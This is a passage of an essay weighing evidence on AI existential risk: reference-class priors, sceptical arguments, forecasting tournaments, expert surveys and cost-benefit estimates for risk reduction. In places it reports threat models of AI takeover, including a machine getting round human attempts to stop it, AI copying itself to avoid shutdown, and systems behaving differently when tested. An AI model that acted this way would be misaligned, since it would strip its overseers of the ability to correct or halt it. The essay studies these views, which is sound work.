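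Another prior comes from how long people have been trying. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, the foundation Karnofsky then helped to run, imagined someone who went into isolation when AI research began in 1956. Each year she learns only how much effort has gone into the field and that nobody has succeeded. Davidson called the probabilities she should hold *semi-informative priors*. If she gave the first year a 1 in 300 chance of success, a generalised form of Laplace's rule lowers the chance a little with each failure, to 1 in 365 after 65 failures. The chance of success between 2021 and 2036 is then about 4%. Measuring by effort instead of years raises the figure, because researchers and computing power have multiplied, so the coming decades will hold a much larger share of all the effort than of all the years.

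Davidson's best guesses in 2021, for AI that could do what Karnofsky had in mind, were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100, with a range of 5% to 35% for 2100. Moving from 20% to Karnofsky's two-thirds takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8, so on this view the claim is hardly extraordinary. The calculation still needs a probability for the first year, which someone has to choose by comparing AI with other ambitious research goals. The resulting prior is also for the technology arriving, not for disaster. If such AI had a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, Davidson's 20% would give a 2% prior for that catastrophe.

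Economic history gives a less favourable prior. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for about two centuries, whereas transformative AI might bring growth of 30% or even 100% a year. At 3% an economy doubles in about 23 years, and at 30% in under three. Karnofsky thinks this is a reasonable ground for scepticism, especially about dates before 2036. He answers that growth looks steady only over the last two centuries. Over thousands of years it has mostly accelerated, and one model that extends the long trend reaches explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Another Open Philanthropy report concluded that both explosive growth and stagnation are plausible. Karnofsky recognises that a trend with a two-century interruption is weak support for a date, but it does make it harder to treat growth of a few percent a year as fixed.

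Enthusiasts' past failed predictions of human-level AI, which people also cite as a reason for doubt, are a poor basis for a strong prior. The history that Karnofsky relies on found only one period of excessive hope, from 1956 to 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and the excitement of the early 1980s was about commercial software for narrow tasks. However, this history came from Karnofsky's own foundation, as did the studies of growth and Davidson's report.

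Failed predictions of danger are more common. MacAskill mentions fears about trains, bicycles, nuclear power, genetically modified crops and the horse manure that once filled city streets. He calls these anecdotes and says he would love to see a proper study of how often people overreact and underreact to new technology. Such a study would have to include leaded petrol and asbestos, which people feared too little. It could not include a disaster that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to study it.

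### Thorstad on growth, Narayanan and Kapoor on adoption

Some sceptics start from a low prior but then give reasons for it that a defender can examine. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad discusses the idea that AI systems will improve themselves until, quite soon, they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks this deserves a heavy burden of proof because it requires growth that accelerates for a long time, and processes that start out that way usually slow down. He gives several reasons to expect the same of AI:

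- Good ideas become harder to find. Keeping up the regular doubling in the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.
- One slow step can hold back the rest. If a tenth of the work of improving AI can't go any faster, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most ten times as fast.
- Computation needs energy, materials and factories, all of which are limited.
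- More computing power has not brought proportionate gains in performance. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in hardware has produced roughly steady improvement.

Thorstad then argues that David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, in the best-known philosophical defences of the idea, don't provide enough evidence to meet this burden. They mostly assume that after each gain in intelligence, another gain of similar size will be about as easy to achieve.

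Thorstad's evidence on chips can also support the other side. Chip density kept doubling because the industry kept adding researchers, and an AI that could do research might supply many more of them. Progress would then speed up if the capacity to find improvements grew faster than the difficulty of finding them. Thorstad argues that nobody has given a good enough reason to expect this, but he doesn't claim to have ruled it out. Some arguments for danger also don't depend on a sudden explosion. The one in the opening section depends on machines becoming more capable than people, which could happen gradually.

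In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead expect AI to resemble electricity or the internet, which changed the world a great deal but over decades. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned buildings and working practices around them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products and adopting those products. They expect adoption, which is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, to go at the speed at which people and organisations can change.

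This leads them to object to stories of AI takeover. Before anyone trusted a system with important decisions, they argue, it would have to work reliably in less important ones, and a system that pursued its instructions in absurd or destructive ways would fail long before that. They call catastrophic misalignment (an AI pursuing goals its makers didn't intend, with disastrous results) a *speculative risk*, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They would prepare for it with measures that also help against ordinary accidents and misuse.

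Their comparison is better evidence for slow change in offices and hospitals than for safety in general. Physicists went from discovering fission to testing a nuclear bomb in under seven years, without waiting for wide adoption. The point about reliability is stronger, but it depends on a system behaving in important situations much as it did in minor ones. People who take the risk seriously deny that this holds for a system capable enough to detect when people are testing it.

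### Priors and specific objections

A sceptic may be expressing a low prior or raising a specific objection, and the two call for different answers. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative" in a 2024 interview quoted in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025). Those words express a prior. She then added that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about our values, which is a specific objection that someone could try to test on existing systems.

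Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct three arguments that are common in the press. One is that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI already does. Another is that AI becomes dangerous only through human recklessness, ignorance or malice, so addressing those is enough. Neither gives a reason to think catastrophe improbable. The first could be true even if the risk were 50%, and the second is about how best to reduce the risk.

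Their remaining argument, which does bear on the probability, is that humanity will have several chances to stop, such as when deciding whether to build a superintelligent machine, give it weapons or leave it switched on. Pinker's version was "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues agree that choices made before such a machine exists could prevent disaster. They have little trust in the later chances, because a machine far better than people at planning and persuasion could probably get round human attempts to stop it. A sceptic who accepts Thorstad's case would reply that nobody has shown such a machine is coming.

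Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the same kind of difference on a larger scale, using language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI and find where optimists and pessimists first disagree. On existential risk, 40% of these first disagreements were about what causes what, 26% were about forecasts, 19% were about present or past facts, and 11% were about values. The guests on one podcast don't represent all experts, and the models had to fill in premises that speakers left unstated.

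In one of their pairs, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, gave both kinds of reason. He argued that people have found countermeasures to each new technology throughout history, which is a prior from a reference class. He also argued that everyone will have an AI assistant that blocks manipulation by hostile systems, much as a spam filter blocks unwanted mail. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that an existential catastrophe allows no second chance, which conflicts with the historical argument. More examples of successful countermeasures wouldn't answer him, since humanity survived its early mistakes in all of them. The claim about assistants is easier to settle, because people can build them and see how well they work.

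### The chance that the argument is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg drew attention to a neglected part of any such estimate in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). They were interested in safety reports, such as those which concluded that the Large Hadron Collider, a giant particle accelerator near Geneva, had almost no chance of destroying the earth. A tiny probability in a report is the probability of disaster if the report's argument is sound. The overall probability is

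P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound. Sempere's way of discounting an argument, in the opening section, has the same form.

Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in a billion, and 1 in 1,000 such reports contains a serious flaw. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 when a report is flawed, the total chance is about 1 in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Serious flaws occur even in careful work. In 1954, American physicists tested a hydrogen bomb that exploded with about two and a half times the force they expected, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would stay inert.

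The formula doesn't supply the chance of disaster if the argument fails. If that chance is 1 in a million rather than 1 in 1,000, the total in the example is only about 2 in a billion. So we still need a prior, and people who disagree about reference classes will disagree about this number too. A flaw in an argument for safety removes the reassurance it gave, but isn't itself evidence of danger.

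The same reasoning limits how confident anyone can be that AI or engineered disease poses no threat. Suppose a sceptic has an argument that puts extinction this century at 1 in a million. She is 95% confident that the argument is sound, and without it she would put the probability at 2%. Her overall probability should be about 1 in 1,000. To stay near 1 in a million, she would have to be almost certain of her argument or think extinction almost as improbable without it. Ord pointed out that this also applies to MacAskill's prior. Someone who gives 10% weight to Ord's 5% and the rest to a prior near zero starts at about 0.5%, and needs a likelihood ratio of about 22, rather than one in the millions, to reach 10%.

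The formula discounts arguments for doom in the same way. When confident people on either side account for uncertainty about the arguments, their estimates move back towards what they would have believed without those arguments.

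## What forecasting records and shifts in expert opinion show

Arguments about reference classes would matter less if someone could show whose judgment of existential risk is better. Researchers can't test that judgment against extinction itself, but they have brought together forecasters who disagree about the risk, paid them to persuade each other, and checked their predictions about nearer events.

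### The existential-risk tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants included 80 *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly about politics and economics up to two years ahead. The other 89 were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks. Over four stages, participants explained their forecasts, compared them in teams and revised them. The institute gave prizes for explanations that helped others forecast better.

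Since nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, the Forecasting Research Institute rewarded participants for predicting the others' forecasts, a method called *reciprocal scoring*. It counted the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period as a catastrophe, and a population below 5,000 as extinction. The medians for 2100 come from the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and from Rose Hadshar's summary of the AI results, written with the institute.

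| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The expert figures for AI come only from AI specialists. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. The two groups were much closer on spending, and both gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks.

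Few participants changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence as Bayesians. They think it makes more sense if people look for support for their existing beliefs when events are unlikely to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

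There are also more mundane explanations. Participants complained that feedback on a forecast could take more than a week, and that discussion threads were poorly suited to complicated disagreements. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Those who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas, and 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. So the 3% figure is poor evidence of what AI specialists in general believed.

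People who were good at predicting others' forecasts, a skill Beckstead's framework requires, gave lower estimates of risk. Among the best fifth of superforecasters on this measure, the median for extinction by AI was 0.088%. But superforecasters are a small community who often talk to each other. Their advantage came from predicting one another's forecasts, so reciprocal scoring would reward them for any error they share.

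Small probabilities are also hard to elicit. In a separate survey, the public's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds than when they answered in percentages. One of the institute's staff expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who were more used to thinking about probabilities, but nobody had yet tested this.

### Eight weeks of trying to agree

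The institute then looked for the cause of the disagreement by giving a smaller group more time. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics who had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. Nine were superforecasters. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and other well-informed people, many recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

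They worked together for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The sceptics read Karnofsky's essays on why this may be the most important century and questioned specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

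| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Persuasion explained little of even this small change. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said it was because governments and the public were taking the danger more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

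Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main problem either. Both groups also thought powerful AI was likely. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI will outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks by 2100, slightly above the worried group's 88%. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave similar chances, 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics, to a broad set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years. Several sceptics said they found even a 1% risk alarmingly high.

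The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

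The starting medians of 0.10% and 25% correspond to odds of 1 to 999 and 1 to 3, which differ by a factor of 333. If both groups had thought the arguments equally strong, their priors would have had to differ by that factor. The study found that the sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. But the worried group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, so the groups disagreed about likelihood ratios too. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't measure how much each difference contributed to the gap. Separating them would be hard, because distrust of long arguments comes partly from past cases.

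The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes the closest anyone has come to running Beckstead's test by persuasion. The worried side failed to persuade capable people who had listened carefully, and one reader commented that this was "an extremely strong signal" that the argument wasn't good enough. But the sceptics typically said that theoretical arguments didn't persuade them and that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would, so they might have rejected even a sound argument. They had some reason for caution, because complicated arguments about the future have often been wrong.

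### The predictions that came due

By late 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
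|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' median date for the Olympiad gold was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. Each of these four results favours the view that the experts understood AI progress better, by a factor of about 2 to 4. Multiplying the four factors gives about 65, but that would be right only if the results were independent. They probably all came from the same unexpectedly fast improvement in language models, so the combined factor is probably much closer to 4 than to 65.

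Across all the questions, however, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts overestimated its progress more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The assumption that the world changes slowly therefore did well in general but badly on AI.

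The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risk, and found no clear relationship for any of the risks. This is weak evidence, because the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations. Still, neither side can yet cite its short-run record as a reason to trust its estimate of extinction risk.

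A forecaster who underestimated AI's abilities may still be right that AI won't kill everyone. After the tournament, participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100, assuming that AI able to replace human labour cheaply arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1%, up from the 0.225% they had given for extinction by AI without that assumption. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. So a superforecaster who learned that she had greatly underestimated AI progress should, by her own estimate, raise her figure more than fourfold, to about 1%, which is still a sixth of the experts' figure.

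She might need to go further if her 1% partly reflects a belief that people will have decades to notice problems and respond, because her mistake about speed weakens that belief too. The tournament's results don't show by how much, because none of the resolved questions covered whether a capable AI would turn against people or whether people could stop it. The theory of AI danger depends on the answers to both questions, as well as on rapid progress.

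### Experts still behind, and enthusiasts too early

The institute has since set up a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, which it surveys every month. In the panel's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the great majority of forecasts were far more conservative than AI company heads' claims about imminent superintelligence. The median expert still expected major advances, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040.

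Some of the panel's forecasts soon looked too low. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a set of very hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the Forecasting Research Institute took this as a sign that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. But a reader pointed out that the score meant solving five of 15 problems, and that earlier models had already solved three of the 15 between them.

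*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes the panel's survey of April and May 2026, during which something similar happened. Participants forecast the length of software tasks, measured by how long they take a human expert, that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The figure then stood at 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

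The superforecasters on this panel were no longer clearly more cautious than the experts. Their median forecast for AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at non-physical work was 2047, assuming it arrives this century, while the experts' was 2050. Since 2025, they had also raised their expectations of AI's effect on society about twice as much as the experts had. They were more likely to expect the effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive, with 70% saying so compared with 58% of the experts.

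Forecasting itself is another case. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* begins with a dispute about when AI would match the best human forecasters, in which the statistician Nate Silver said 10 to 15 years and the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two. In August 2026, de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, withdrew his year-old view that AI was not close to doing so, though by then he was working with a company that sells AI forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professionals still beat a team of the ten best programs, but by a margin far too small to rule out luck, so Cowen's estimate was much closer. These contests mostly use ordinary questions that soon have answers, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that nobody yet knows how well the programs' skill carries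 over to other kinds.

People who expect rapid change have also been badly wrong. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who now warns about AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still needed radiologists in 2021. Elon Musk, who has warned about AI for longer, predicted in 2019 that a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road by the end of 2020, but Tesla missed that deadline.

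Both of those predictions were about AI doing a job in the world, while the sceptics' worst errors were about test scores. A few cases prove little, but this is the pattern Narayanan and Kapoor would expect if AI methods improve much faster than people can put them to use. On this record, sceptics can't assume that the next capability is decades away, and someone who predicts a catastrophe soon after AI passes some test may be repeating Hinton's mistake.

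### Whom the argument has persuaded since 2013

Beckstead's test also applies to informed opinion over a longer period. When he published his essay, few prominent AI researchers had publicly called AI a threat to human survival, and Karnofsky himself was doubtful. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* describes how Karnofsky changed his mind after Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and an open letter on AI safety. He concluded that he had "misjudged" the subject and that no academic field had the relevant expertise.

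Around 2021, Karnofsky returned to the lack of experts in *AI Timelines*. He wrote that his forecasts contradicted no expert consensus, but that no robust consensus supported them. He agreed with critics that the discussion was small and insular. His foundation had paid outside specialists to review its reports, and their objections had not changed his conclusion. He thought waiting for a mature field to form would be a mistake, because that might take decades and people with good rebuttals might not publish them until the idea had become influential.

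Surveys of AI researchers show a more complicated change, in which the typical researcher came to expect powerful AI sooner but did not report a higher chance of disaster. Katja Grace and her colleagues asked published researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 how likely it was that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly in the long run, for example through human extinction. The median answer was 5% each time. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which the researchers thought machines had an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047.

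The 5% estimate was never negligible, and researchers had given it before the subject became respectable. The biggest change was in how many eminent people would say publicly that the risk was serious. In May 2023 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among hundreds who signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yudkowsky had written ten years earlier that failing to convince any experts would be a grave warning sign, but by 2023 some experts were plainly convinced.

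The statement gave no probability, so someone who thought the risk was 1% could sign it as readily as someone who thought it was 50%. Later documents also need careful interpretation. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Bengio chaired, describes experts as divided on how likely we are to lose control of AI. Employees published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in July 2026, but it records only the views of those who chose to sign. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a panel of 272 experts thought 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk were at least 10% likely to have catastrophic results within five years. But according to the news report *Preprint warns of catastrophic AI risks if no action is taken*, "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction.

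The public has grown more uneasy as well. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025. In the institute's 2026 survey, 42% of the public expected AI's overall effect on the country to be positive, a smaller share than among the experts. But the public also expected slower progress. Its median date for AI that could reliably do eight-hour software tasks was 2037, compared with 2030 for the experts. Many people therefore seem to dislike AI for reasons other than the argument that superhuman machines will soon escape control.

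### The people who were not persuaded

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio for work on neural networks. He has heard their arguments and still thinks they greatly exaggerate the danger of AI. On the equal-weight view, anyone who counts Hinton's and Bengio's opinions as evidence should count LeCun's too. In the interview that Koçak and colleagues analysed, he argued that people will develop AI gradually and correct problems as they appear, and that advances spread through the industry too quickly for any one company or machine to gain a lasting advantage. If one developer kept a large lead for several years, that would weaken his second argument.

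The superforecasters in the tournament had different reasons. Some thought that killing everyone would be extremely hard because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. Others expected people to defend themselves, regulate AI, or keep it away from critical systems. The worried participants replied that an AI might need to succeed only once, and that companies would hand over control to save money. In the later study, changing the threshold from existential catastrophe to the death of 60% of humanity raised the sceptics' median to 1% and the worried group's to 32%. Disagreement about whether people in remote places would survive therefore explained only a small part of the gap between the groups.

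Koçak and colleagues found that pessimistic conclusions rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones, an average of 5.85 against 5.47. They suggest that pessimists may have felt they had to argue more fully. A commenter on the institute's study similarly argued that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why, while a sceptic can point to the record. That explains why the worried side relies on long arguments, but it doesn't make those arguments more reliable.

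### Why opinion moved

Selection accounts for some of the apparent agreement. People who fear AI are more likely to study its dangers, answer surveys about them and sign statements. If half of a field were worried, and worried members were four times as likely to sign a letter, 80% of the signers would be worried. Only about 15% of the researchers Grace and her colleagues contacted in 2023 responded. Selection can't explain why Hinton changed his mind, and it is a weaker explanation of changes over time unless the kind of person who answers has changed too.

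Some critics suspect a commercial motive behind warnings about AI. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* claimed that the idea of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. *Big bang, low bar* replies that the scientists giving these warnings include leading figures such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and that *Nature* dismissed them without assembling comparable expertise on the other side. The suspicion is somewhat plausible for executives, whose companies may look more valuable if people think their products could end the world, but much less so for professors with nothing to sell. Karnofsky was also wary of relying on AI developers to forecast AI, which he compared to relying on oil or solar companies to forecast climate change.

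Social influence is harder to rule out. In the 2023 study, few things would change participants' minds more, on either side, than their own peers changing theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues think this was mainly because a friend's change of mind suggests new information. Even so, researchers who follow Hinton because they trust him add little to the evidence he provided. The 2023 statement may also have made it safer for people to admit a worry they already had, which would fit the unchanging 5% in the surveys.

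New evidence explains the rise in expectations of AI's abilities well. Those expectations rose among both experts and superforecasters after AI systems did things that most forecasters had thought unlikely, even though superforecasters belong to a different social circle and most have no stake in AI companies. There is no comparable record of the two groups' estimates of extinction risk converging. When the institute followed the same sceptics through a period of heavy news coverage of GPT-4, their median estimate of that risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

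So someone who dismissed advanced AI as science fiction in 2013 now has good reason to think she misjudged the technology, and she can no longer say that serious people reject the danger out of hand. She has much less reason to adopt the most worried participants' risk estimates of 20% or 25%. Many people who came to take AI seriously still put the risk at a few per cent or below, and most of those with the best forecasting records have not been persuaded to go higher.

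## Does the case for reducing existential risk depart from common sense?

If someone puts the risk of extinction at 1%, what she decides to do about it depends on what she thinks humanity would lose. One case for reducing existential risk is based on everyone who might live if humanity survives. Another is based mainly on people alive today and uses the kind of calculation governments already use for road safety and air pollution.

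### Everyone who might live

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own. It has about 10¹³ stars, so if an advanced civilisation could sustain 10¹⁰ people around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people. On this estimate, each second of delay in settling it means losing more than ten trillion possible lives.

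Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, even though this argument seems to favour developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so settling them a few decades late loses almost nothing compared with never settling them. He calculates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. A utilitarian, who wants as much total well-being as possible, should therefore concentrate on minimising existential risk.

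Bostrom assumes that an extra happy life is no less valuable when many others exist or when it comes later. He thinks his conclusion could still hold if both assumptions were relaxed somewhat, but it could not hold under the discounting that governments use. At a constant discount rate of 3% a year, which is common in American policy analysis, saving seven trillion lives 1,000 years from now is worth about as much as saving one life now.

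The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill wrote the best-known defence of strong longtermism. They argue that in the most important decisions people face today, the options that do the most good are those with the best effects on the far future. They also argue that when so much is at stake, a person ought to choose one of those options unless it violates a serious moral constraint or requires too great a personal sacrifice. Someone could accept the first claim without accepting this duty.

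### The cost-benefit case

Bostrom also considered what follows if only existing people count. Extinction would then take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive when he wrote. He thought this made extinction risk comparable to world poverty or disease, and so "a very important but not completely dominating concern". He added that some people now alive might live long enough to enjoy an advanced civilisation, which would give them more to lose from extinction but also a reason to want faster progress.

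Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that this narrower concern already justifies far more spending. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. For the next century, they take Toby Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

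1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

or about 1.85% in each decade if the risk is constant. They propose a package of measures for the United States, including prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms-control work and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. They work out the benefit as follows:

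1. The world has fewer than nine billion people, so a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine of them. Lowering the risk by 0.1 points therefore saves about 180,000 of the 330 million Americans in expectation.
2. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at between $7 million and $16.5 million, based on what people will pay to avoid small risks. At the lowest value, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
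3. If the whole benefit comes after ten years, discounting it at 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.

The package passes a cost-benefit test even if only Americans alive in 2025 are counted. They would receive about 80% of the life-years saved, and this benefit, worth about $517 billion, exceeds the cost. Shulman and Thornley consider these inputs very cautious. If the package instead reduces risk by 0.5 percentage points, each life saved is valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3%, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

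The formula contains the reduction in risk but not the risk itself. If the package removes a fixed share of the danger, however, a lower risk shrinks the benefit in proportion:

| Risk per decade | Benefit, cautious inputs | Benefit, generous inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.85% | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| 0.185% (ten times lower) | $65 billion | $805 billion |
| 0.0185% (a hundred times lower) | $6.5 billion | $81 billion |

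If the risk is a tenth of the original, a $400 billion package passes a cost-benefit test only with the higher value of life and the lower discount rate. If it is a hundredth, the package fails even with those inputs, because eliminating the risk completely would be worth only about $300 billion.

Parts of the package can pass a cost-benefit test even if the whole fails. Shulman and Thornley allow at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. On the cautious inputs, this spending pays for itself if it removes less than a five-hundredth of the AI risk they assume. If the risk is a hundred times lower, the spending has to remove about 15% of it, which is much harder but not absurd. Most of the money goes on pandemics, and the case for that spending doesn't depend on forecasting anything unprecedented. One estimate put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. If a pandemic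 that bad comes about once a century, lowering the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures would cost.

The least certain input is how well the measures work. Shulman and Thornley claim that, across a huge number of imagined worlds that fit our evidence, the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000, or 0.1 percentage points. They call this a low bar, but the figure is a judgment rather than a measurement. On the cautious inputs, the package must reduce the risk by about 0.06 percentage points to break even. A sceptic could accept every figure for the risk and still reject the package because she doubted it would achieve that reduction.

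The post *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* repeats the exercise with lower estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament (the XPT). The forecasters gave a 3.85% chance that some disaster would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. Removing one hundredth of that risk would be worth about $44 billion to the US government. The superforecasters gave a 0.73% chance of such a disaster from AI, and removing one hundredth of that risk would be worth about $8 billion. The author had not checked the calculations. They are based on each disaster killing only a tenth of humanity, so they probably understate the benefit.

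Covid-19 prompted the economist Charles Jones to ask a similar question about A.I. The United States gave up nearly 4% of a year's output to limit a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), Jones assumes a one-off 1% risk of extinction in ten years' time, half of which spending could eliminate, and gives future generations no weight. Optimal spending in his model is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, or 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%.

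In his model, though, the best amount to spend is zero if the risk is below about 0.24%, as it would be if the true risk were a tenth of his 1%. This result depends on his assumption that even the first dollars buy little safety, since spending a whole year's GDP would remove only half of the avoidable risk. Shulman and Thornley think cheap opportunities remain because governments have done so little, and if they are right, some spending is worthwhile even at the lower risk.

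### Beckstead's appeal to common sense

Beckstead tried to base the longtermist case on judgments that most people share. His 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project starts with a case from Parfit. A community can conserve its resources or use them up. Using them up makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse for many centuries afterwards. But the choice affects who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who suffer later would never have existed if the community had conserved. Using up the resources therefore isn't worse for any of them, as long as their lives are still worth living. Almost everyone still thinks the community should conserve.

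Beckstead then uses his Principle of Scale to extend this judgment to very large numbers of people, so that a lasting improvement in their lives matters enormously. The argument concerns how well future people live if there are any, so it can appeal to someone who sees no value in creating extra people. He says explicitly that it is not an argument for preventing extinction. It would give such a person a strong reason to prevent a permanent tyranny, but perhaps none to prevent a painless extinction.

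Common sense supports the judgment about conservation but doesn't clearly support the extrapolation from it. A commenter suggested that people might accept the principle for those living at the same time but reject it when comparing people in different eras. Beckstead thought the most questionable assumptions were that the future will contain an overwhelming number of people and that we can improve their lives.

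He had defended the second assumption a year earlier, in *Common sense as a prior*. Some people told him that the far future would matter overwhelmingly if we could improve it, but that they doubted we could. He replied with an argument in three steps:

1. People can improve some broad feature of the world, such as education, government or science.
2. If they do, later generations will probably handle their problems and opportunities better.
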